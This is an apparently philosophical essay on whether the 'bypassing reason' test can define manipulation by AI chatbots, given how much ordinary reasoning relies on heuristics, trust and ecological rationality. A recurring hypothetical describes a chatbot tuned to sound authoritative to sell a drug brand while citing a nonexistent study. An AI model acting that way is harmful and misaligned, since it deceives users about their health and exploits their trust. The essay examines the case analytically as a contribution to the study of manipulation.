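# The objection that ordinary human reasoning is itself heuristic, and what it means for defining AI manipulation

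## What the bypassing test says and why shortcuts threaten it

Manipulation influences what a person believes or does by means other than coercion or rational persuasion. Coercion uses force or threats to leave the person no acceptable alternative, while rational persuasion gives them evidence and arguments to weigh. Philosophers disagree about what else an influence needs before it counts as manipulation. The disagreement now matters in practice because AI companies and governments want chatbots that inform people without manipulating them. A common proposal, the bypassing test, is that an influence is manipulative when it changes belief or action without engaging the person's capacity to reason.

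Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether a new medicine is safe to take with one they already use. The chatbot gives a fluent, confident answer and cites a study. The person accepts the answer and takes the medicine without opening the study. This is ordinary behavior. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 22% reported using chatbots for information about treatments. Among the 34% who used them for some health purpose, only 5% called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful.

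One can argue either way about whether the chatbot bypassed this person's reason. The person looked at none of the evidence on the medicine and was moved largely by how the answer read. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of generative AI for helping people manage type 2 diabetes, calls this danger the "fluency illusion", in which well-structured, confident language gives an impression of authority that the content may not deserve. Still, the person could explain that they believed the answer because there was a study behind it and it read like the work of someone who knew the subject. Those are reasons of a sort, and most people probably have no better ones for most of what they believe about medicines.

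The person used a heuristic, or shortcut, which is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores most of the available information. Here the rule was something like "believe a confident answer that comes with a source". Such a rule relies on cues, which are observable features from which a person infers something they have not observed. The person could see the answer's tone, fluency and citation, but not its accuracy. They also treated the answer as testimony, which is the act of telling someone that something is so, considered as a source of belief and knowledge for the hearer. Whether a machine can testify in the full sense is disputed. Finally, the person showed deference by letting the answer settle the question. They took a source's word in place of their own judgment, or at least gave it much more weight.

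Psychologists often sort mental processes into two kinds. Type I processes are fast and automatic, and people have little awareness of how they work. Type II processes are slow, effortful and conscious, and people use them for tasks such as comparing two mortgage offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that many influences that look manipulative, such as framing effects, are associated with Type I processes. This suggests a simple way to apply the bypassing test: if reason is the slow process, any influence that works through the fast one bypasses reason. By that standard, the chatbot bypassed the patient's reason. But a pharmacist whose white coat and steady manner satisfy a customer who never asks to see the trial data would also be bypassing reason, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. The two-process picture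 also doesn't fit trust very well, because someone may decide after long thought to trust their doctor, and then believe each thing the doctor says without further thought.

### The test in use

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Moti Gorin rejects what he identifies as the dominant view in the literature, that manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. By rational capacities he means the abilities to revise beliefs in line with basic logic, to assess options against one's beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust these in light of new information, and to act on the resulting judgment. An influence bypasses these capacities if it does not engage them at all, and subverts them if it engages them but prevents them from working properly. The view is appealing partly because of the contrast with rational persuasion. If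 persuading people properly means engaging these capacities, then manipulating them presumably means failing to do so.

Writers on AI have adopted the bypassing test. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which describes how Google DeepMind tests models for manipulation, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", and they list exploiting heuristics and biases as one way of doing so. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, says that manipulation often uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to "bypass deliberative scrutiny". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational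 agency". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a slightly different criterion, influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and concedes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Some of these definitions already require more than bypassing. Anthropic's includes the word "illegitimate". Akbulut and colleagues require that the influencer act deliberately and exploit heuristics, which is presumably worse than merely triggering them. These extra conditions may largely determine which cases count as manipulation. Anthropic's constitution also accepts that people can healthily rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia whose information they cannot easily verify, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. A patient who relies on a doctor this way does little or no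 independent reasoning about the drug. So there has to be a difference between trust that bypasses a person's rational agency and trust that does not, and the word "bypass" does not explain what it is.

### The objection in five steps

The worry about shortcuts can take the form of an argument:

1. Manipulation is influence that bypasses reason.
2. Much of what people ordinarily believe and choose runs on shortcuts and trust.
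3. Much of that is rational.
4. So the fact that an influence works through a shortcut or through trust does not show that it bypassed reason.
5. So the test needs a further criterion for deciding which influences bypass reason, and the word "bypass" does not supply one.

Statement (1) is the test, written as a definition. Not everyone who writes that manipulation bypasses reason is defining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that some may only be describing something manipulation does, perhaps to explain what is wrong with it. The objection has less force against them, because explaining why manipulation is bad doesn't require as precise a meaning of "bypasses" as deciding whether a given chatbot reply is manipulative.

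Statement (2) is hard to deny. Nobody has time to reason from the evidence about every drug, used car and weather forecast, and on many questions a layperson who tried would do worse than one who simply asked. The argument depends more on statement (3), which a defender of the test might well dispute. Support for (3) comes partly from work on ecological rationality, the view that a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably serves a person's ends in the environment where they use it. It also comes partly from theories of when hearers may believe what others tell them.

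The step to (4) works only if "reason" keeps the same meaning throughout. A defender can consistently use it to mean conscious deliberation, so that a perfectly rational shortcut still bypasses reason. But then an enormous amount of sensible trust bypasses reason too, and (1) makes manipulators of the pharmacist, the encyclopedia's editors and anyone who gives a stranger directions. If "reason" instead means an ability to respond to good grounds, whether or not one stops to think about them, the pharmacist no longer counts as a manipulator, but the defender has to say which shortcuts respond to good grounds. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises the problem for chatbots in particular, noting that testimony and influences that activate heuristics also bypass rationality but are not manipulation on that account.

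In a variation on the medicine case, two patients ask two different chatbots the same question. Each gets a fluent, confident answer with a citation, which neither patient opens. The developers of one chatbot have tested it thoroughly on questions about drugs, and the study it cites exists and supports the answer. The developers of the other have tuned it to sound authoritative so that people will buy a particular brand, and the study it cites does not exist. The patients see the same kinds of cue and respond to them in the same way. If bypassing is purely a matter of what goes on in the patient's head, then either both answers bypass reason or neither does. Yet most people would want to call only the sales-tuned answer manipulative. The difference between the two cases lies outside the patient's head, in whether the cues accompany accurate answers and in what the developers were trying to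 do.

### How strictly to read "bypass"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reaches a similar difficulty by considering how literally to take the word "bypass." In its running example, Irving wants Tonya to do something she does not plan to do, and giving her reasons has failed. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, exaggerate the advantages, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his.

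On a strict reading, bypassing reason means producing behaviour with no input from deliberation. The standard examples are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning, which are almost certainly much less effective than people imagine. The strict reading covers these but misses nearly everything else, since none of the ten tactics on Irving's list removes Tonya's deliberation completely. A guilt trip, for example, works because she thinks about what she owes him. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This version handles framing effects and other cognitive biases well, but it handles nagging and peer pressure badly, because the target can hardly fail to notice them. The medicine case is also an awkward fit, because the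 patient notices the confident tone and the citation but may not notice how much these persuaded them.

On a loose reading of the test, an influence bypasses reason whenever it brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. The guilt trip then counts as bypassing, but so do many influences that nobody minds. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the effects of smoking. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. People dress up for job interviews, although a suit worn once is poor evidence of what they are usually like.

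The interview is the closest of these to the chatbot. The candidate has chosen the suit as a cue to make an impression, and an interviewer who warms to the candidate because of it has responded to something other than merit. It still seems odd to call this manipulation. We could treat "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and call dressing up a harmless kind, but we would still need a way to tell the harmful kind from the harmless.

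An obvious repair is to widen "reason" so that some appeals to emotion count as rational persuasion. A sharp separation of reason from emotion looks doubtful anyway, since fear is a sensible response to the prospect of lung cancer. But a salesman can also frighten a healthy person into paying for a useless scan. So one still has to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is very nearly the question people hoped the test would answer.

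If "reason" includes good heuristics and well-placed trust, then the patient who relies on a reliable chatbot has reasoned well enough. The bypassing test then depends on what makes a heuristic good or trust well placed. One possible answer is that good shortcuts are the ones that track reasons. Several philosophers similarly define manipulation as interference with a person's ability to track reasons. According to the encyclopedia entry, such a definition is hard to assess until its defenders choose among the many notions of reason, which include objective, subjective, procedural and ecological ones. The same difficulty applies to defining good shortcuts this way.

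### How much the objection proves

The five steps support the conclusion that the bypassing test is incomplete. It needs a further criterion to settle when influence through a shortcut or through trust engages reason and when it bypasses it. The steps do not show that the test is useless and should be dropped from definitions of manipulation. That stronger conclusion would require showing that the missing criterion can identify manipulation by itself, without asking whether reason was bypassed. This might turn out to be true. For example, if the criterion were that the influencer does not care whether the person ends up with good reasons, one could apply it to the sales-tuned chatbot's developers without asking what their product bypassed.

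An incomplete test can still be useful. If someone could make patients believe things by stimulating their brains directly, we wouldn't need a theory of heuristics to see that this bypassed their reason. Even after setting out these problems, the encyclopedia entry grants that there is something plausible, "even compelling", in the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason. But the test as it stands doesn't settle the case of the medicine answer, which is much closer to what chatbots do all day.

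Those who want to keep the test can say that a manipulator triggers a heuristic in conditions where its cue no longer tracks what the person relies on it to track. Gorin rejects the test, arguing that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Neil Levy discusses nudges, which steer choice by changing how options are presented without removing any. He denies that they bypass reasoning at all, because a well-designed nudge presents reasons to mental mechanisms that have the function of responding to reasons of that kind.

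## The case for bypassed reason as the mark of manipulation

When a doctor recommends a drug by showing a patient the trial results, the patient can check them. An eighty-year-old might decline because the benefit looks small or because the trial included nobody over seventy. For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion works only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Defenders of the bypassing test think of manipulation as a way around that scrutiny. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, adds that someone with a good case for an option could usually just make it, so an influencer who avoids the person's judgment may well be serving interests other than that person's.

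The test also explains why manipulated consent seems invalid. A signature on a surgical consent form matters because it expresses the patient's decision. If the surgeon got the signature by bypassing the patient's assessment of the operation, it doesn't express that decision. Harm can't explain why the consent seems invalid, because the patient may have needed the operation. Sunstein makes the same point about someone who is manipulated into buying a car and ends up enjoying it. People tend to ask "Why wasn't I allowed to decide for myself?" when they discover that they were manipulated.

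Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case of bypassed reason if it worked the way people imagine. Suppose a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to see, and half the audience gets up and buys a Coke. Nobody has lied to them or threatened them, the drink costs what it always costs, and many of them enjoy it. Most of the usual objections therefore don't apply. Something still seems wrong, and it is hard to find a reason except that the buyers' own judgment played no part.

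Defenders can connect these points by appealing to autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many conceptions of autonomy require some critical reflection on one's own motives and choices. When an influence escapes this reflection, the resulting choice is not fully the person's own, even if it turns out well. If so, the test both identifies manipulation and explains what is wrong with it.

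### What has to be missing or damaged

Few shortcuts meet the strict reading of the test, which requires that deliberation contribute nothing to the result. In the medicine case, a shortcut gave the patient a belief about the drug, which the patient then used to decide what to do. So on this reading the pharmacist does not count as manipulating the patient, but neither does the sales-tuned chatbot.

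According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Eric Cave distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things they consciously favor, from motives they are not conscious of. What he calls motive manipulation works by engaging the unconscious motives. For example, a buyer might spend a week comparing fuel economy while an advertisement showing a glamorous couple plays on a wish for status that the buyer doesn't know they have. The buyer deliberates, but is unaware of one of the motives behind the choice.

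For Cave, then, it matters which motive a shortcut serves. A patient who believes a confident answer because they want to take their medicine safely is acting on a conscious concern, even if they have no idea how confidence affects them. A chatbot that won them over by appealing to an unconscious wish for approval would be engaging in motive manipulation. But the sales-tuned chatbot can rely entirely on the patient's conscious wish to be safe. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives, so this is a problem only for someone who uses his account as a general definition.

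On the hidden-influence view of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation requires that the person be unaware of the influence. Influence that works through mental shortcuts often meets that condition. Few readers notice how much a fluent style adds to their confidence in an answer, whether the answer is accurate or invented. If a developer deliberately makes accurate answers fluent so that people will believe them, the view seems to count that as manipulation too.

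Alan Strudler, whom the encyclopedia entry also quotes, has a narrower condition that works better here. He thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behavior "only because the person is unaware of that chain". We can test for this by asking what would happen if the person found out. A customer who learned that they trust the pharmacist partly because of the white coat would probably still take the pills, but a patient who learned that a company had tuned its chatbot to sound authoritative to sell a brand would probably stop believing it. If people do react this way, Strudler's condition separates the two cases. But he offers it only as a sufficient condition, so it leaves open whether an influence that works just as well after disclosure is manipulative.

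Other writers say that manipulators hide their purpose. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Iago, for example, poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. On this view, a shortcut used openly and for an obvious purpose is harmless, but the developers who present a sales tool as a neutral medical adviser are manipulating people. This account works well for the chatbots but badly for the teenager who nags for a new phone, since everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants.

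In Joseph Raz's version, manipulation has to damage the way a person makes decisions, but nothing has to be hidden. He argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint may be reasoning well about terrible options, while someone whose friend has talked them into a panic may have excellent options but be too frightened to compare them.

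But to say that an influence perverts decision-making, we need some idea of what healthy decision-making is. If it includes trusting a reliable pharmacist, influence through that trust need not pervert anything, but if it consists only of weighing evidence, nearly all influence through shortcuts does. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp come closer to the second view. Their definition of psychological manipulation, which Sunstein quotes, covers intentional influence that works by changing mental processes "other than those involved in understanding". Under that definition, the pharmacist who puts on a steady manner to reassure customers may again count as manipulating them.

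Sunstein notes that "perverting" needs a definition, and proposes that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. He keeps "sufficiently" because without it, a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice might count as a manipulator. The standard is also objective, since it depends on whether the influencer engaged the person's judgment enough, whatever the person believes.

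Two of Sunstein's examples apply this to shortcuts. In one, officials warn that skipping a precaution will triple a person's chance of dying from heart disease, when the chance would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. In the other, officials tell households how much money they lose by not conserving energy, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. He thinks this is probably not manipulation, since people "remain fully capable of assessing overall effects". Both messages take advantage of a quick reaction. For Sunstein, whether that is manipulation depends on how much deliberation the message allows and how much the decision calls for.

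This is probably the best version of the test, but it depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Sunstein accepts that the word leaves the test somewhat open, and thinks it should. He also credits the philosopher Anne Barnhill with raising a kind of case that may not fit. Some judgments are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food. Changing that liking with vivid pictures and associations may well be manipulation, even though the judgment never called for deliberation. Sunstein sets this problem aside, but it makes it harder to use the test to answer the objection from shortcuts, because that objection holds that a great many ordinary judgments are properly automatic.

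### Definitions in law and company policy

Lawmakers and AI companies have borrowed from several of these versions. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if the aim or the result is to materially distort people's behavior (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The law firm Stevens & Bolton, summarizing the Commission's guidelines on the ban, connects the distortion with an impaired ability to decide, which is close to Raz's account. Since the article lists subliminal techniques separately, it evidently also covers manipulation that people can perceive. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

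Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU ban applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Their definition for Google DeepMind has no such condition. Under it, exploiting heuristics or misrepresenting information can circumvent a person's capacity to reason, and they treat the attempt as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a chatbot exploits people's trust in confident language to sell them a harmless and fairly cheap vitamin. That would count as manipulation under the DeepMind definition but would probably fall outside the EU ban.

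Besides giving a short definition of manipulation, Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists legitimate ways to change someone's mind, which are sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". It rules out techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It also suggests that Claude should be suspicious of any influence that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person who learned of it. This test is close to Strudler's condition, and to the sense of betrayal that Sunstein thinks often marks manipulation. It doesn't determine when a habit of trust counts as a weakness, but a developer could apply it to the sales-tuned chatbot without settling that question.

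OpenAI has relied more on general commitments. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ruled out using them for "manipulation" or "undermining human autonomy", in a statement of principles that defined neither term. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had warned against "steering users with an agenda", which makes the influencer's purpose central, much as Belohrad does. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

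That aim is broader than avoiding manipulation, and it can count both for and against people's use of shortcuts. A patient who accepts a reliable answer about a drug gets no better at reading medical studies, but may be better able to choose because they have learned something they needed to know.

### Control in place of deliberation

Defenders of the test can answer the objection better by arguing that people can be in control without deliberating than by insisting that they deliberate more. An experienced driver on a familiar road may be thinking about dinner, but will brake if a child steps out. Similarly, someone who trusts a pharmacist without a second thought would stop and ask questions if told to take forty pills at once.

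On this account, reason is engaged as long as a person can monitor a shortcut (notice signs that it is going wrong) and override it (do something else instead). An influence bypasses reason if it disables either ability. Sunstein's remark about households that can still assess the overall effects of saving energy suggests a similar view.

The account handles several cases well. Trusting a pharmacist no longer bypasses reason, because the customer can ask about side effects or go elsewhere. A seller does bypass the buyer's reason if he invents a ten-minute deadline so that the buyer has no time to check anything. Irving also bypasses Tonya's reason when he makes her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his, because he is attacking the ability she would need to catch him.

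One of Sunstein's examples also poses a problem for this account. After the US Federal Reserve issued a new rule on overdrafts, banks that wanted customers to opt in to costly overdraft protection urged them not to "lose" it. Sunstein considers this manipulation, citing the banks' self-interest and the surrounding context. But if households can see past a loss frame about energy, bank customers can presumably see past one about overdrafts. A defender of the account could reply that something else in the context made the fees harder to assess. Otherwise, the two cases differ mainly in the banks' aims rather than in the customers' control over their choices.

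Overt pressure raises a different problem. A parent whose teenager nags for a phone knows what is going on and can refuse. One reply is that nagging wears down the parent's ability to override the pressure. The encyclopedia entry describes Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulation can exhaust people's resistance to temptation, and Robert Noggle's theory that manipulative pressure makes people act against their own better judgment. Either would fit a parent who gives in when worn down and later regrets it.

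Neither fits a parent who calmly decides that a quiet week is worth the price of a phone. This parent is still in control. A defender can deny that the parent was manipulated, which is not absurd, since the parent knowingly made a poor bargain. Or the defender can accept that some manipulation is just pressure and does not bypass reason, but then the test covers only part of what people call manipulation.

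Shortcuts that people cannot monitor are a harder case. People cannot observe how fluency makes a sentence more believable to them, or how framing affects their choices. A patient may agree to an operation with a 90% survival rate and never know that hearing of a 10% fatality rate would have put them off. The surgeon who chose the frame did not disable the patient's control over this process, because the patient had none. But a cinema audience has no control over how a subliminal message affects it either. If manipulation requires disabling a control that people would otherwise have had, then subliminal messaging, the clearest case of manipulation, does not count.

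The defender could say instead that an influence bypasses reason whenever control is absent, whatever the cause. This handles the cinema case, but it also counts every influence through an unobservable shortcut as a bypass, including the reassuring effect of the pharmacist's manner.

Asking whether people can control the result seems more promising. The surgical patient can't observe the framing effect, but they know they are about to agree to an operation, and they can work out that 90% surviving means 10% dying. In the imagined cinema case, people still have control if the message only makes them want a Coke, because they can notice the wish and stay in their seats. They don't have that control if the message somehow makes them walk to the counter.

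This still fails to separate the two chatbots, because both patients could have opened the citation or called a pharmacist before taking the pill. A defender might reply that the invented study disabled one of the patient's checks, since a patient looking for signs of trouble would have noticed a missing source. That is plausible, but the patient with the honest chatbot also looked for a citation and found one. The check failed for the other patient only because the cited study didn't exist. So to say that the developers disabled this patient's control, a defender has to look beyond the patient's ability to monitor and override, and ask whether the signs the patient was monitoring were still reliable.

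## The case that shortcuts are rational in the right environment

Whether a sign is reliable depends on where a person uses it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought the same was true of rationality in general. *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) retells one of his examples, an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks erratic until one notices the uneven ground. Human choices that look foolish in isolation may likewise make sense in the setting where people make them. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since one blade alone won't explain how scissors cut. He also denied that people normally search for the best option. Someone buying a house, for example, may decide what would be good enough and take the first house that qualifies, which Simon called satisficing.

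In the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his research group developed these ideas into the study of ecological rationality. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, judge a heuristic by how well it suits the environment in which someone uses it. They begin with a rule for deciding whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if they have a certain kind of rapid heartbeat. The rule uses few of the hospital's measurements, but it classifies patients more accurately than some fairly complex statistical methods.

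Gigerenzer's group claims that ignoring information can make people more accurate, not just faster, even when the information takes no time or effort to get. If shortcuts only saved time, a defender of the bypassing test could say that people who use them give up some rationality for convenience.

### Take-the-best

The group's best-known example is a heuristic called take-the-best, for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose someone wants to know which of two German cities has more people, and knows a few yes-or-no facts about each. They would proceed as follows:

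1. Start with the most valid cue. A cue's validity is the number of correct inferences it gives divided by the number of inferences it allows. Having hosted an exposition has a validity of 0.91, so when only one of two cities has hosted one, that city is the larger 91% of the time.
2. If the cue favors one city, stop looking. If both cities have hosted an exposition, or neither has, go on to the next cue, such as having a soccer team in the top division (validity 0.87).
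3. Choose the city that the deciding cue favors. If the cues run out, guess.

Take-the-best ignores everything else the person knows once one cue has decided the matter. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with other methods on 20 real-world data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The other methods included multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases, and tallying, which counts the cues in favor of each option and weights them equally. They also included a "minimalist" heuristic, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. The researchers fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on another. The averages below come from Todd and Gigerenzer.

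| Method | Cues used, out of 7.7 available | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases it had already seen, but it lost nine points on new ones, while take-the-best lost only four. Take-the-best finished three points ahead, a modest lead given that guessing would get 50%. But Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

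The minimalist heuristic did six points worse than take-the-best on new cases, although they differ only in the order in which they check cues. So a good part of take-the-best's success comes from knowing which cues to check first. People have to get that knowledge from somewhere, and it goes out of date if the environment changes.

### Why ignoring information can help

Any set of past cases contains both a real pattern and a lot of accidents. A method flexible enough to capture every detail will capture the accidents too, and then make bad predictions from them. Statisticians call this overfitting. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain it with a standard formula for a method's expected error:

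total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe how a method performs across many samples from the same environment. Bias is the difference between the true pattern and the average of the patterns the method finds. Variance is how much those patterns differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method could remove. A simple method tends to have more bias because it can't represent complicated patterns, but it often has less variance because it is less able to fit accidental patterns in a particular sample.

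They illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 observations. Allowing a curve more bends made it fit the sample more closely, but its predictions for other days improved only up to a point and then got worse. They then invented a place where they knew the true temperature curve. A curve too simple to match the true one made better predictions than a very flexible curve that could have matched it exactly.

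The advantage of take-the-best comes from low variance. It ignores how cues depend on one another, and estimates of those dependencies are often wrong when there are few cases to learn from. When Gigerenzer and Brighton changed the heuristic to account for them, its accuracy on the city problem fell to about that of more complex machine-learning methods. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) discuss a business rule that treats customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase. The rule is probably quite biased, but a manager has only one number to estimate.

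Someone who has checked perhaps a dozen medical answers in their life is in a similar position. If they tried to work out how tone, length, layout and citations together predict accuracy, they would probably learn mostly chance patterns. They might do better to follow the one cue that has usually worked.

Simple rules are still not better in general. Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an environment in which take-the-best had no bias and still predicted less accurately than the version that allows for dependencies. The ranking of two methods can also reverse as more data comes in. They describe every heuristic as a bet on what the environment is like.

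### How knowing less can win

Under the recognition heuristic, a person who recognizes only one of two things infers that it scores higher on whatever is being compared. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The rule works here because large cities come up more often than small ones in newspapers and conversations, so a city people have heard of is more likely to be large.

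To see how often the rule should succeed, suppose someone takes a test covering every possible pair from a set of N cities, of which they recognize n. When they recognize only one city in a pair, choosing it is right with probability a, the recognition validity. When they recognize both, whatever else they know gives the right answer with probability b, the knowledge validity. When they recognize neither, they guess. The number of correct answers they can expect is:

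n(N − n)a + ((N − n)(N − n − 1)/2)(1/2) + (n(n − 1)/2)b

The first term covers pairs in which the person recognizes only one city. There are n(N − n) of these, because each recognized city can appear with each unrecognized one. The person gets a share a of them right. The second term covers pairs in which the person recognizes neither city and guesses, which is right half the time. The third covers pairs in which the person recognizes both cities and has to use further knowledge. Dividing the total by N(N − 1)/2, the number of pairs in the test, gives the person's expected accuracy.

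Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters taking a test on the 100 largest German cities, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The youngest has heard of none of them, so she guesses throughout and gets 50%. The eldest has heard of all of them, so only the third term applies to her, and she gets 60%. The middle sister recognizes 50. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 contain one city she recognizes, and she can expect to get 2,000 of those right. She can also expect 612.5 correct answers from the 1,225 pairs in which she recognizes neither city, and 735 from the 1,225 in which she recognizes both. Her expected score is about 67.6%.

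She wins because recognition is a better guide than her other knowledge, and she can use it on half the test. When she learns a new name, her chance of being right rises from 50% to 80% in pairs with a city she still doesn't recognize, because she no longer has to guess. In pairs with a city she already knows, her chance falls from 80% to 60%, because she can no longer use recognition. The gains are larger until the 60th city, when her score peaks at about 68% and then declines. Whenever a is greater than b and both stay fixed, learning more names eventually makes a person less accurate.

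In real life these probabilities change as people learn. To allow for this, Goldstein and Gigerenzer ran a computer simulation that added 83 German cities in order of how many Chicago students had heard of them. Even with two highly valid facts about every city, the program did worse when it recognized all 83 than when it recognized only 23. With nine facts about each city, the effect nearly disappeared.

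### Whether people use these shortcuts

The formula gives the score of someone who follows the rule, but doesn't show that anyone does. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore gave 22 students in Chicago pairs drawn from Germany's largest cities. When students recognized only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average. Oppenheimer (2003) objected that most people who recognize Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities. Almost any theory of judgment would therefore predict that they choose Berlin.

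Oppenheimer also asked Stanford students to compare invented cities, such as "Heingjing", with real places they knew for reasons unrelated to size, such as Chernobyl. The students judged the real place to be larger less than half the time. Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, replies that this was a different task, because nobody can say how well recognition predicts size in a set that includes invented cities. That objection is reasonable, but the result still suggests that people won't follow recognition when they can see it has little to do with the question, which is some evidence that they use the heuristic sensibly rather than blindly.

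An experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, which Goldstein reports, supports the same conclusion. Whether people recognize a Swiss city is a good guide to its population but almost useless for judging its distance from the center of Switzerland. Participants' answers agreed with the recognition heuristic 89% of the time for population and 54% for distance. However, when Pohl selected pairs of mountains for which recognition was barely better than chance, people still largely relied on it. People seem to notice when a cue doesn't suit a type of question, but not when someone has picked the examples so that the cue fails, which matters for manipulation.

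Researchers also disagree about whether people ignore everything else they know. Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth told participants that some of the cities they recognized had no international airport, which suggests a smaller city. Participants still chose the recognized city 82% of the time, down from 95% when they had no information about airports. Richter and Späth took the drop as evidence against the heuristic. Goldstein reanalyzed the data person by person and found that most participants chose the recognized city almost every time, while others apparently switched to another strategy. He accepts that researchers know little about why people differ in this way.

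The objection to the bypassing test doesn't depend on settling this. It requires that people decide many things from a small part of the evidence, and someone who considers whether they recognize a city and one fact about airports is still doing that. It is harder to say how far results about city sizes apply to medicine or politics, where people often struggle to find out whether they were right.

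### Rationality as reliable success

In 2019, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt used ecological rationality to defend nudges against the charge that they treat people as irrational. Douglas quotes the definition Schmidt relies on in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*. Under this definition, a decision is procedurally rational to the extent that the person's way of deciding, given their psychology, lets them "reliably achieve" their ends in that type of environment.

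The definition concerns the procedure, so a good result reached by luck doesn't make a decision rational. Douglas reads "reliably" to mean that the procedure would probably still serve the person if their circumstances or psychology were slightly different. The procedure is judged by how well it serves the person's own ends, given the mind they actually have. On this definition, people can be rational when they settle for a good enough option, ignore relevant information, or even decide automatically and without awareness.

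If "reason" in the bypassing test means procedural rationality in Schmidt's sense, trusting someone without a second thought can be rational. Customers who trust pharmacists this way usually get medicines that are safe for them, so their trust is rational, and a pharmacist who influences them through it has not bypassed their reason. This supports the objection's third statement, that much of what people do by shortcut and trust is rational. On this reading, a defender of the test can no longer conclude that a process lies outside reason just because it is fast or automatic.

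It also means that examining only a person's mental process cannot show whether an influence bypassed reason. *Inquiry under bounds*, a philosophical discussion of bounded rationality, argues that we must never ask whether a process is rational or irrational "full stop", because the same process can work well in one environment and badly in another. This looks like the right kind of account for the two patients, whose mental processes were alike even though one used an honest chatbot and the other a sales-tuned one.

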